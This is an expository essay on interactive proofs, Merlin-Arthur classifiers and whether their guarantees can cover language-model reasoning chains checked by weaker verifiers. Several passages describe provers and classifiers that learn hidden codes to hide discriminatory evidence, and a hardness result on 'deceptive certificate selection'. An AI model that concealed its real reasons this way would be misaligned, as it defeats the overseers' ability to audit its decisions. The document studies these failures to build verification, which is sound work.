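# Extending Merlin-Arthur guarantees from single classifications to chains of reasoning

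## Interactive proofs and the question about reasoning chains

In an interactive proof, a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to convince it that a statement is true. The prover supplies the evidence, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. The verifier is trustworthy but can compute far less than the prover, which it doesn't have to trust. László Babai and, independently, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985 in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Researchers now apply it to cases where a language model writes a long argument for its answer and someone with less skill or time has to decide whether to believe it.

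### The prover and the verifier

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a way to colour a large map with three colours, so that no two neighbours match, can require an enormous search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each border once. The finished colouring is a certificate, which is the evidence a prover sends. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

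A proof of this kind needs no conversation. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, described it as a proof that can be "written down in a book", and contrasted it with one explained in class, where listeners can interrupt the lecturer at the crucial points. Writing for the book is harder because the author has to answer every possible question in advance. The paper's model therefore lets the verifier ask questions and toss coins, but the verifier must accept a very small chance of being wrong.

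Two conditions define an interactive proof. Here, L is the set of inputs for which the statement is true, and x is the given input.

- Completeness: there is an honest prover such that, for every x in L, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: for every prover whatsoever, and every x outside L, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε_s.

In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) require both error terms to be at most 1/3. This bound is conventional, since repetition can reduce the errors later. "Completeness" and "soundness" also refer to probabilities. Completeness is the chance that the verifier reaches the right answer with a helpful prover, and soundness is the chance that an adversarial prover does not lead it to a wrong one. The soundness error is ε_s.

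The probabilities come from coin tosses made during the exchange, not from a random choice of x, so the guarantee holds for every input, including the worst one. The verifier doesn't need to know anything about the prover's program. It is enough for the verifier to trust the randomness of its own coins, as the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) points out.

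The 1985 definition gives the prover "infinite power", and this premise has opposite effects on the two conditions. It makes soundness stronger, since no amount of cleverness or hardware will get a false statement through. It makes completeness weaker, since the honest prover whose existence the definition requires may need a computation that nobody could ever run. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a proof that a prover with a polynomial amount of memory would do just as well, but a machine with that much memory can still run for exponential time. (There is also a relaxed notion, the interactive argument, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines as protecting only against provers that run in polynomial time.)

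### An example: two graphs that differ

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can convince somebody that two graphs are isomorphic by showing them the renaming. Convincing them that no renaming exists looks much harder, because graphs with n points have n! possible renamings and nobody has found a short certificate that rules them all out for every non-isomorphic pair.

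*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gave an interactive proof for this problem, graph non-isomorphism. Both parties see the graphs G0 and G1, and the prover claims they are not isomorphic. One round goes as follows.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin c, which comes up 0 or 1, and takes the graph Gc.
2. It renames the points of that graph by a permutation π, drawn uniformly from all n!, and sends the resulting graph H to the prover.
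3. The prover answers with a bit b, its claim about which graph H came from.
4. The verifier accepts the round if b = c.

For example, let G0 be a path of four points and G1 a star with one point joined to three others. Both have four points and three lines. Renaming the points doesn't change how many lines meet at each one, and only the star has a point where three lines meet, so the prover can always identify c. Large graphs may have no such obvious difference, and the prover may then need its computing power to try one renaming after another until one fits. The verifier only has to rename points and compare two bits. If the graphs are not isomorphic to each other, H is isomorphic to exactly one of them, so an honest prover always passes.

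Now suppose the claim is false, so that some renaming τ turns G0 into G1. Renaming G1 by π is then the same as renaming G0 by τ followed by π. Because π is uniformly random, the combination is uniformly random too. Every possible H is therefore as likely when c = 0 as when c = 1, and by Bayes' rule the probability that c = 0, given H, is still 1/2. So the prover's answer matches the coin with probability 1/2, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

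An error probability of one half is too high to be useful, but repetition shrinks it quickly. If the verifier runs ten rounds, with a fresh coin and a fresh permutation each time, and accepts only when all ten answers are correct, a cheating prover passes with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. With twenty rounds, the probability is below one in a million. An honest prover still passes every time. The rounds can also run in parallel. In the version by Goldreich and colleagues, the verifier sends m graphs in one message, receives m bits back, and errs with probability at most 2^−m.

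This works only if the rounds are independent. If the verifier used one coin toss for all ten rounds, a cheating prover could answer 0 every time and pass all of them half the time.

In many protocols the honest prover also fails sometimes, so a verifier that required every run to succeed would reject too many true statements. It can take a majority vote instead. Babai and Moran (1988) show in *Arthur-Merlin Games* that if the error on either side starts below 1/3, the majority over k independent runs errs with probability below 0.943^k. This bound is still above one half after ten runs, but falls to about 0.3% after a hundred.

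### One message, public coins, many rounds

The names Arthur and Merlin come from Babai's version of interactive proofs. In Babai and Moran's account, King Arthur recognises Merlin's "supernatural intellectual abilities" but does not trust him. *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, a later paper by Babai, calls Merlin "infinitely intelligent but never trusted". Merlin stands for every prover, honest or not.

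In a Merlin-Arthur (MA) proof, Merlin sends a single certificate, and Arthur then tosses coins and checks it. The University of Waterloo's lecture notes *Randomized Verification* give an example about arithmetic circuits, which compute polynomials through additions and multiplications. Merlin claims that a given circuit has a smaller equivalent and sends the smaller circuit as his certificate. Arthur compares the sizes and then runs a fast randomised test of whether the two circuits compute the same polynomial. Merlin cannot fit his certificate to the coin tosses because he sends it before they happen.

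An Arthur-Merlin proof, AM, reverses the order. Arthur tosses his coins first and shows them to Merlin, Merlin replies with a certificate that may depend on them, and Arthur decides without further randomness. The difference is easiest to see in the soundness conditions for a false statement, with w for the certificate and r for the coins:

- MA: for every w, the probability over r that Arthur accepts (x, w, r) is at most 1/3.
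- AM: the probability over r that some w exists with which Arthur accepts (x, w, r) is at most 1/3.

The AM condition is harder to meet because Merlin sees the coins before he picks a certificate, so he can choose the best one for those coins. Arthur can still turn any MA proof into an AM proof by repeating his check often enough. There are 2^ℓ certificates of length ℓ bits. If Arthur repeats the check until the error for each certificate is below (1/3) × 2^−ℓ, the chance that any of them fools him is at most the sum of these errors, which is below 1/3.

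A general interactive proof, IP, lets the verifier keep its coins private and exchange messages with the prover over a number of rounds up to polynomial in the length of the input. The graph protocol above is a short example, with one question and one answer, and it fails if the prover can see the coin. Even so, such proofs can establish just as much without secrecy. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any proof with private coins has a public-coin counterpart that needs at most two more messages, and Babai and Moran construct a public-coin proof for graph non-isomorphism directly. They also show that any proof with a fixed number of moves can be reduced to two moves, whereas proofs whose number of moves grows with the input appear able to establish much more.

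These ideas entered machine learning in several ways, and the most relevant here is the Merlin-Arthur classifier from *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). A helpful prover called Merlin and an adversarial one called Morgana select parts of an input to show to Arthur, the classifier. Arthur's measured error rates bound how informative Merlin's selections are about the right answer.

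### Reasoning chains

That classifier makes one decision from one piece of evidence. A language model, a program trained to continue text, usually produces a longer output, generating it piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text so far. On all but easy problems, it can write out intermediate steps before it answers. A reasoning chain is a sequence of such steps from a problem to an answer. Asked what twelve pens cost at three for two euros, a model may write that twelve pens make four groups of three, that each group costs two euros, and that the total is therefore eight euros. Each step depends on the problem and the steps before it. Chains for hard problems are much longer, and a mistake near the beginning can invalidate every later step that depends on it.

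Readers most need a guarantee when they cannot solve the problem themselves. Shu and colleagues describe how models now search for proofs in frontier mathematics. Experts then read these proofs or check them with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. There is usually no such program for an argument in ordinary language. The reader may know that the model scores 90% on some test, but that average does not show whether a particular answer is right. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, compares the reader to a patient facing a risky operation, who finds it useful to know that one patient in a hundred dies but wants to know whether they will be the one. The natural response is to ask the model follow-up questions, but the notes observe that people often still cannot tell afterwards whether the answer was right.

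Complexity theorists worried about errors in long arguments well before language models existed. Babai and Moran give the example of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up more than 5,000 pages published over a century. They write that a proof of that length very likely contains an oversight, and that what matters is the chance of a significant one, which they call an elusive notion. They contrast it with a randomised test of whether a 300-digit number is prime. Each run would expose a composite number with probability above one half, so a composite number would pass a thousand runs with probability below 2^−1000. Babai and Moran consider the result of this test much more certain than the classification theorem. The test checks one claim repeatedly, using coins that the verifier tosses itself. A reasoning chain is more like the classification proof, which makes thousands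 of different claims and in which no coin toss determines how often a mathematician makes a mistake.

A model can be treated as the prover, its chain as the certificate, and the reader or a cheaper model as the verifier, but the classical definitions do not automatically apply to this arrangement. It is appealing partly because, as *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues, checking one step at a time is much less demanding than judging a whole answer. But completeness means that an honest prover exists, and Gozon and Tian stress that this gives no method for computing one, let alone for training a model of limited size to behave like one. The classical verifier is also a fixed algorithm with proven soundness, whereas a language model in that role, according to *Trust but Verify*, may reject good arguments and accept flawed ones whenever it works near the limit of its competence.

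The probabilities can also change meaning. A false-acceptance rate measured on a set of test problems is an average over those problems, against the provers tested. The classical soundness error is an upper bound that holds for each input and against every prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sorts earlier guarantees by this difference, which is easy to miss because people call both numbers "soundness".

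Can a Merlin-Arthur-style guarantee cover a long reasoning chain when both the agent that writes it and the agent that checks it have limited computing power? If so, what must a protocol assume about the prover, the verifier and the steps? A satisfactory answer would give an upper bound on the probability that the verifier accepts a chain with a wrong answer and a lower bound on the probability that it accepts a good one, both derived from quantities that can be proved or measured. Most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions. For example, assuming that the verifier can solve every problem alone would make the guarantee trivial and the chain unnecessary.

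## What the Merlin-Arthur classifier guarantees for one decision

The Merlin-Arthur classifier fixes a flaw in a simpler design that has no adversary. In that design, one program selects part of an input and another classifies the input from that part alone. Even if the classifier is usually right, the selected parts may not be good evidence for its answers.

Suppose every picture shows either a boat or an island, and that sea and sky are equally common in both. Merlin could send Arthur the part of the picture that contains the boat or island, but he could also send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Once Arthur has learned this code, he classifies every picture correctly, although a patch of sea is no evidence of a boat. His decisions depend on which patch Merlin chose to send, so anyone who inspected the patches for the reasons behind those decisions would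 be misled. Wäldchen and colleagues call this cheating and credit Yu and colleagues with pointing it out. Two neural networks that train together for accuracy can arrive at such a code without anyone intending it. When Wäldchen and colleagues trained such a pair on five digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, the classification error stayed low even though the selected pixels carried little information about the digit.

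Morgana makes the code risky. She receives the same pictures as Merlin but tries to make Arthur answer wrongly, and Arthur sees only one patch and doesn't know who sent it. Under the code above, she can make him answer "island" by sending the sky from a boat picture. Arthur can protect himself with a third answer, "Don't know", which he gives whenever a patch could come from either kind of picture. But then Merlin can't use sea or sky either, and has to send something that Morgana cannot find in pictures of the other class, such as the hull of the boat.

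Two error rates describe how well this works, each taken for whichever class is worse:

- The completeness error ε_c is the share of data points on which Arthur, given Merlin's feature, does not name the right class.
- The soundness error ε_s is the share on which Arthur, given Morgana's feature, names the wrong class.

"Don't know" therefore counts as a failure for Merlin but not as a success for Morgana. An Arthur who always answers "don't know" has a soundness error of zero and a completeness error of one, so the two errors need to be read together. Both are averages over the data, unlike the classical errors, and anyone with a test set and a Morgana can measure them.

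The guarantee depends on Arthur judging one feature at a time. In debate, an alternative design where two provers argue before the same verifier, he would see both features together, and Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset on which this makes the cheating possible again. Each data point is a pair of numbers and shares each number with one point of the opposite class. For example, (3, 4) shares its 3 with (3, 2) and its 4 with (5, 4). Neither number alone is evidence of the class. Merlin always sends the smaller number, and Arthur picks the largest point that fits what he sees. For (3, 4), Merlin sends the 3, which fits (3, 2) and (3, 4), and Arthur correctly picks (3, 4). If Morgana adds the 4, she only confirms his choice. If Arthur saw the 4 alone, he would pick (5, 4) and name the wrong class. Debate would need extra conditions on Arthur or the data to have a comparable guarantee.

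### Precision and information

A feature selector is a function M that picks a part M(x) of each data point x. For an image, M(x) is a set of pixels with their values. Merlin and Morgana are both feature selectors, so they can only send parts of the input. This restriction no longer applies once a prover writes its own evidence.

Let c(x) be the true class of x, either −1 or 1. The precision of a feature z taken from a data point y is the probability that another data point containing z belongs to the same class as y:

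Pr(z; y) = P[c(x) = c(y) | z ⊆ x]

Here x is a random draw from the data. The average precision of Merlin, Pr(M), is the mean of this value over all data points y, with z = M(y). The condition is only that x contains the feature, whether or not Merlin would have chosen that feature for x, so the patch of sea has precision 1/2 with or without the code.

The precision Pr(M) gives a lower bound on how much information Merlin's features provide about the class. If both classes are equally common, the class of a random data point carries one bit of information, and the features provide on average at least 1 − H_b(Pr(M)) bits of it, where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This bound is zero at a precision of 0.5, about 0.53 bits at 0.9, and one bit at 1. If the classes are not equally common, the entropy of the class replaces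 the 1 in the formula.

For small features in simple data, one can measure precision directly by collecting all the data points that contain a given feature. In richer data, a feature large enough to indicate the class will probably never occur twice in the same dataset. One could train a generative model to fill in the rest of the picture, but it may put water around every ship because the training pictures always had it there, and nobody has a way to bound its error. Wäldchen and colleagues avoid these problems by deriving a lower bound on precision from ε_c and ε_s.

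### A perfect adversary

Their Theorem 2.7 covers any fixed strategy for Merlin, good or bad. Arthur chooses his best response, knowing that Morgana can search every feature without limit and will fool him wherever she can. ε_M is the share of data points on which he still fails, either because Merlin doesn't convince him of the right class or because Morgana convinces him of the wrong one. By the theorem, Merlin's precision is exactly 1 on some subset containing at least 1 − ε_M of the data.

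The proof starts by discarding the points on which Arthur fails. Suppose that two of the remaining points, x and y, belong to different classes, and that x contains the feature Merlin sends for y. This feature convinces Arthur of y's class, since he doesn't fail on y. Morgana could therefore send it for x and make Arthur answer wrongly, so x would already have been discarded. No such pair can remain, so each feature Merlin sends for a remaining point determines the class of every remaining point that contains it.

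A perfect Morgana is feasible for small data tables. The census records Wäldchen and colleagues use have 14 columns, so there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them. But the theorem bounds Merlin's average precision only on a subset of the data, and his average over all the data can be below 1 − ε_M.

### Fish and fruit

The counterexample has 14 pictures in two classes. In the first class, six pictures each show a different fish, and one picture shows six fruits. In the second class, six pictures each show one of those fruits, and one picture shows all six fish. Merlin sends a fish whenever a picture in the first class has one, and a fruit whenever a picture in the second class has one. Arthur takes any fish as proof of the first class and any fruit as proof of the second.

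This fails only on the two crowded pictures, one of the seven in each class, so both error rates are 1/7. But each fish appears in two pictures, one from each class, so its precision is 0.5. With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six of each, the error rates would fall to 1% and the precision would still be 0.5. Theorem 2.7 holds here because leaving out the crowded pictures makes every feature decisive.

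Asymmetric feature correlation, written κ, measures how far a dataset permits this. Take any set F of features and one class l, and look only at the data points that contain at least one feature from F. For each feature z in F, compare how much of each class it covers among those points:

κ_l(z, F) = P[z ⊆ x | x in the other class, x contains a feature from F] / P[z ⊆ x | x in class l, x contains a feature from F]

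Let l be the class in which the fish appear alone. Each fish appears in one sixth of the fish pictures in that class and in the only fish picture in the other class, so the ratio is 1 / (1/6) = 6. To define κ, we find the largest ratio among the features from a set F in each data point of class l that contains at least one of them, and average these ratios over those points. κ is the largest such average over all choices of l and F. For the fish-and-fruit data, κ = 6.

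Computing κ for real data would require searching all possible sets of features. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ cannot exceed the number of features in a single data point. If features are rectangular cutouts of a fixed size, this limit is roughly the number of pixels. If any set of pixels can be a feature, the limit grows as 2 to the power of the number of pixels, which is too large to be useful.

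### Provers that can fail

For large inputs, Morgana can't search everything either, so a low soundness error may only mean that she searches poorly. The relative success rate α corrects for this by comparing her success with Merlin's on data points that contain a feature Merlin uses to convince Arthur of class l. Merlin's rate is how often he convinces Arthur of l on the points that belong to l. Morgana's rate is how often she finds a convincing feature on the points that belong to the other class. α is her rate divided by his, for whichever class l gives the smaller result. Morgana doesn't have to succeed every time or find features that Merlin couldn't.

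With B for the class imbalance (the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller), Theorem 2.11 is:

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B)

The proof first groups all the features with which Merlin succeeds for one class. By completeness, this group covers at least 1 − ε_c of that class. Morgana could use the same features to fool Arthur on points of the other class that contain them, and when such a feature is present, she finds one at least α times as often as Merlin does. Soundness limits how often she fools Arthur, so these points must be rare. Relative to the group's coverage of its own class, they amount to at most ε_s / (α(1 − ε_c)). Individual features can be worse evidence than the group, but by the definition of κ this multiplies the ratio by at most κ. Bayes' rule then converts the ratio into a precision. The separate term ε_c accounts for the points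 where Merlin fails, since his features there might be worthless.

On the fish-and-fruit data, with α = 1, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.36 on the precision, which is actually 0.5. Without κ, the bound would be 0.71, which is wrong because it exceeds the true precision. As the number of fish and fruits grows, the bound approaches 0.5 from below, so it can't be improved much in general.

To illustrate how much κ and α matter, suppose the completeness error is 0.05, the soundness error is 0.01, and the classes are balanced.

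| κ/α | Precision at least | Information at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 bits |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 100 | 0.44 | none |

These error rates are excellent, but the bound guarantees nothing once κ/α passes about 78, because it then drops below 0.5, the precision of a useless feature. The 0.94 in the best row is an average over features. By Markov's inequality, at least 70% of Merlin's features have a precision of 0.8 or more, but any single one might be useless.

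The errors are also measured on a finite test set, so Wäldchen and colleagues add √(ln(4/η) / 2N) to each of them, where N is the number of test points and η is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 10,000 points and a risk of 5%, this adds about 0.015, and the middle row of the table falls from 0.85 to 0.73. Another term covers any difference between the test data and the inputs the classifier receives in use.

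### The experiments

Wäldchen and colleagues compared the bound with the true value on data simple enough to find that value by counting. They used two pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, and let the provers reveal a fixed number of pixels. In one version, both provers were optimisers that searched for the best pixels separately for each image. In another, both were U-Nets, neural networks designed to mark regions in images, which learned to predict a good selection. In a third, Merlin was a U-Net and Morgana an optimiser. Arthur was a neural network in all three, trained with more weight on resisting Morgana than on agreeing with Merlin.

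The researchers then estimated precision by finding every image that contained a selected feature. One feature from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them fours, and one from a 2 appeared in 16, all twos. When Merlin could reveal many pixels, the bound was close to the measured precision. With few pixels, the bound dropped sharply, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits and the formula uses the result for the worse class. The hybrid version gave a pessimistic bound because Morgana could optimise on the test images, while Merlin had only what he learned in training.

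In all the experiments the bound stayed below the measured value, which Wäldchen and colleagues take as evidence for their assumption that κ and α are modest constants. This evidence is rather indirect, because κ describes the worst set of features in the dataset, and a large κ would have no visible effect unless the trained Merlin happened to find that set. The experiments support only the narrower claim that these provers didn't exploit such a set on these digits.

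The other test concerned deliberate concealment. The researchers used the UCI Census Income dataset to build a classifier that accepts only men, as a model of a discriminating employer. Merlin could send Arthur a single column of each person's record, and a penalty of strength β discouraged Merlin from sending the column "sex". A weight γ set how much Morgana counted in Arthur's training.

With γ = 0, soundness played no part. Without a penalty Merlin simply sent "sex". At β = 3.5 he switched to a code, sending "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and the discrimination went on with an innocent-looking explanation. With γ = 0.67 and a soundness of at least 90%, this no longer worked. At β = 3.5 Merlin sent "sex" in spite of the penalty. At β = 10 he hid it, but accuracy fell to 0.45, which Wäldchen and colleagues describe as close to chance. (Arthur can also abstain, so 0.45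 isn't strictly comparable to coin-tossing, and it would help to know how often he was right when he did answer.)

Methods that explain a classifier after the fact did much worse on the same task. The team trained six ordinary networks to discriminate by sex, each while keeping the "sex" column low in the explanations of a different popular method. The networks reached about 98% accuracy, and the column wasn't very prominent in any of the explanations.

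### What the guarantee leaves open

Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset, as Wäldchen and colleagues admit. They argue that a large κ should be hard to exploit, because Merlin and Arthur would have to learn a strange set of features from the training data that still worked on the test data. Finding such a set should also be computationally difficult.

*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) turns the computational part of this reply into a theorem. In its setup, Merlin and Arthur conspire to use certificates with the lowest possible precision while keeping error rates that will satisfy an auditor. Finding the best such deception is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

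The proof encodes a known hard problem in the deception: given a network of points joined by lines, choose k points with as many lines among them as possible. Each point becomes a data point outside the class, and each line becomes two data points inside the class and two certificates for them. One certificate occurs only in those two data points and has precision 1. The other also occurs in the two outside data points for the ends of the line, so it has precision 1/2. The conspirators want to use as many of these bad certificates as they can, but the auditor's limit on soundness errors lets them cause errors on only k outside data points, so they have to solve the original problem.

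Even an approximate solution is hard to find if a conjecture about dense regions in random graphs is true. In that case, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to come within a factor smaller than about m^(1/8) of the worst deception, where m is the number of certificates. This limit is weak, because m^(1/8) is only about 5.6 for a million certificates, whereas the gap between what an auditor can observe and the worst case can be of order m. Wäldchen acknowledges this, and also that the theorem concerns worst cases. People routinely train classifiers, although that is also NP-hard in the worst case.

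For α, Wäldchen and colleagues recommend giving Morgana an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's. An auditor checking a company's hiring system would bring their own Morgana. They wouldn't need to trust the company's Arthur, but they would need to match the computing power behind its Merlin. Equal power may still not be enough, and Wäldchen and colleagues give a worst-case example. One class consists of images with exactly k non-zero pixels whose values add up to a number s. Each has a partner image in the other class that contains the same k pixels among many others. Merlin shows the k pixels for the first class and any k + 1 non-zero pixels for the second. Arthur classifies every image correctly by checking the sum or the count, although the k pixels occur equally in both classes. To fool him, Morgana would have to find k pixels in a crowded image that add up to s, which is the NP-hard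 subset-sum problem. Merlin never has to solve it, because the images in the first class have no other non-zero pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues expect the surrounding material to matter much less in real data, but α still enters the formula as an assumption.

The theory also covers only two classes and assumes that every input has exactly one correct class. Real data can violate this assumption, as about 0.6% of the census records match another record in everything but income.

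An informative feature need not be a cause. In one well-known image collection, water is a strong sign of the class "boat" because the photographs happen to show boats on water, and Merlin may legitimately send it. If a feature looks absurd, the theorem leaves two main explanations: the feature really is informative, or the dataset misrepresents how often it occurs with each class. In the census experiment, the researchers had removed the columns "relationship" and "marital status", which correlate strongly with sex. When they put them back, Merlin under the heavy penalty sent mostly "relationship", and the classifier discriminated with 71% accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, since the column does carry the information. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether using it is discrimination.

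### Concepts and retrieved text

Single pixels are poor evidence for classifying complicated images. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a pretrained model to describe each image as a list of concepts, such as the objects in a scene and their shapes and materials. Merlin and Morgana then select from the list, and Arthur sees only their selection. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the pixel version reached 15% completeness and 96% soundness, so Arthur was hard to fool mainly because he rarely recognised anything. The concept version reached 83% completeness and 99.99% soundness. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, completeness rose from 35% to 67%, though an ordinary image classifier reached 76%.

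To apply the theorem to many classes, Turan and colleagues ask a separate yes-or-no question for each class k, namely whether the image belongs to it. Each question has its own error rates, κ and α. The mathematics still holds, but the guarantee is much harder to obtain. With 100 equally common classes, the answer is "no" 99% of the time and carries only about 0.08 bits of information. A simple calculation then shows that the information bound stays at or below zero until precision exceeds 0.99, which is impossible for a typical class when completeness is 83%. Turan and colleagues don't evaluate the bound in their experiments, and they describe the theory as a way to understand their method rather than a certificate for any dataset.

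They also argue that κ cannot exceed the number of active concepts in an image, which would be a great improvement on pixels, but this doesn't seem to follow. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that κ is at most the number of possible features in a data point. That would equal the number of active concepts if Merlin sent one concept, but here his feature is a whole set of them. On the synthetic scenes he sends twelve at a time, and an image with 20 active concepts contains 125,970 different sets of twelve.

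Their tests with misleading training data bear on the causal question. In one set of synthetic scenes, an irrelevant attribute, such as the colour grey, always appeared with a certain class during training. The concept version scored 99.4% on images with this shortcut and 94.2% on images without it, so Arthur still relied on it despite Morgana. Morgana could hardly have prevented this, because the shortcut was informative within the training data. When 5% of the training images lacked the shortcut, the gap shrank from 5.2 percentage points to 0.7.

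Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, applied the protocol to language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. The motive, according to co-author Parcalabescu, is that nothing in the standard set-up forces the answer to depend on the document, so the model may answer from memory or guess. In their training scheme, Arthur is the language model, and the provers hide parts of the retrieved text. Merlin hides what distracts from the right answer, while Morgana hides whatever will make Arthur answer wrongly rather than answer correctly or refuse. Searching every way of hiding text would take exponential time, so both provers hide one word fragment or sentence at a time, record how Arthur's probabilities change, and then hide the pieces with the strongest effect.

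Deiseroth and colleagues trained three models with one to four billion parameters on three question-answering datasets. On Morgana's texts, their models gave wrong answers 25 to 60 percentage points less often than the original models and 2 to 50 points less often than models with ordinary fine-tuning. Their models learned to refuse even though no one had marked any training examples as unanswerable.

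The guarantee has less support than these results. Deiseroth and colleagues treat the correct answer as one class and all other answers as a second. In the original theorem the class is a property of the input, but "correct" describes an output, so it isn't obvious that the whole proof still holds. They also write the precision bound as an approximation without κ, α or B, which amounts to setting all three to 1. Completeness and soundness of 90% each then give a precision of 0.8 and 0.28 bits of information. If κ/α were 6, the same rates would guarantee nothing. The two provers use the same search method, which is some reason to think α is near 1, but this has no bearing on κ.

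A language model gets many questions wrong even with the full document, which would lower the bound, so Deiseroth and colleagues also compute the error rates on just the questions that Arthur answers correctly. On these, they report that the selected text provably accounts for at least 0.3 of the available information on every dataset. This is a sensible way to study how a model uses documents, but a user with a new question doesn't know whether Arthur will answer it correctly. The paper's definition of context is broad enough to include reasoning traces, but as with the image classifiers, the bound concerns one answer and one selection of evidence. Wäldchen had left higher-level reasoning, for example through several rounds between prover and verifier, to future research.

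## What a reasoning chain can certify

The provers in a Merlin-Arthur classifier cannot lie, because they can only send parts of the input. Morgana can mislead Arthur by showing him the sky above a boat, but she cannot add an island to the picture. A prover that writes its own evidence can write the false statement "8051 is divisible by 7" as easily as the true statement "8051 is divisible by 83".

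### Selected and written evidence

Wäldchen and colleagues treat features as parts of the input mainly to keep the notation simple, and they expect their results to extend to more abstract features. For reasoning chains, this would require defining when a problem "contains" a chain, since both precision and κ depend on that relation, but neither of the two definitions that come to mind helps.

A prover can write anything about any problem. If we therefore say that every problem contains every text, the precision of a text is the share of problems that have the same answer as the one it was written about, which is 1/2 when two answers are equally common. Arthur also loses his protection if he sees only the text, as he sees only the feature in the classifier, because Morgana can copy whatever Merlin writes to convince him that one number is prime and use it for a number that isn't.

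If we say that a problem contains a chain only when every step is valid for that problem, precision is perfect, because a valid chain ending in "not prime" fits only numbers that aren't prime. The program that hides the other pixels enforces this rule automatically for images, but for chains someone has to check every step. If we assume that this check has been done, we assume most of what we were supposed to prove.

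Arthur therefore has to see the problem too, so he can compare the chain with it. This creates a difficulty with the word "informative".

### Information that a reader can use

The classifier's guarantee concerns mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It applies to someone who sees only the feature. A reader who sees the whole problem usually has no uncertainty left in Shannon's sense. Let X be the problem, Y the answer and Z the chain. If the problem fixes the answer, H(Y | X) is zero, and so

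I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z) = 0

whatever the chain contains.

The equation 8051 = 83 × 97 shows that 8051 is not prime. It adds no Shannon information, because the number determines its own factors, but it saves the reader a lot of work. A reader who tries the primes in order finds a factor only at the 23rd, which is 83, whereas a reader who has the factors needs a single multiplication. For suitably chosen numbers with many hundreds of digits, no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time on ordinary computers, but multiplying the factors is still easy.

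Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. They start from a set V of prediction rules, which are the ones a particular reader can run. A rule f takes an input x, or no input at all (∅), and gives each possible answer y a probability f[x](y). The reader uses the rule that is least surprised by the true answers on average:

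H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over having no input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The paper uses an infimum because there may be no single best rule. Xu and colleagues also require that the reader always be able to ignore the input, which keeps the measure from falling below zero. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

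With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, although it can never create Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An unlimited reader could decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain text have the same Shannon information about any question. For a reader who knows the language but can't break the code, nearly all the usable information appears only after decryption. A prover that factors 8051 similarly makes information usable to its reader. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate V-information from N samples, typically with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, although a very flexible V can overfit.

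Suppose a reader has time for only one multiplication or division and must decide whether four-digit numbers are prime. None of the numbers has small factors and half are prime, so the reader starts by giving each answer a probability of 1/2. When the reader is shown that 8051 = 83 × 97, they can multiply to confirm that 8051 is not prime. This raises the probability of the right answer from 1/2 to 1, a gain of one bit. A reader with time to factor 8051 without help would gain nothing from the same line, so a chain's value depends on the reader.

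A natural way to score a step in a chain is to take the logarithm of the reader's probability for the right answer after the step and subtract the logarithm before it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this score for a single case, as pointwise V-information, and notes that it can be negative when the input makes the prediction worse. When we add up the scores over a chain, the intermediate terms cancel and the total depends only on the reader's confidence before the first step and after the last one, so it can't show whether the steps were valid.

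A false step can also score well. Suppose the prover writes "8051 is divisible by 7, so it is not prime". The divisibility claim is false, since 7 × 1,150 is 8,050. A reader who does the division will notice the error, but one who trusts the step might raise their probability of "not prime" from 0.5 to 0.99. The step then scores 0.99 bits, almost as much as the real factors.

A false step towards the wrong answer does get a bad score. If the prover claims that no prime up to 89 divides 8051 and the reader's probability for "not prime" falls to 0.01, the score is −5.6 bits. But only someone who already knows the answer can calculate the score, so it doesn't help a reader with an unsolved problem.

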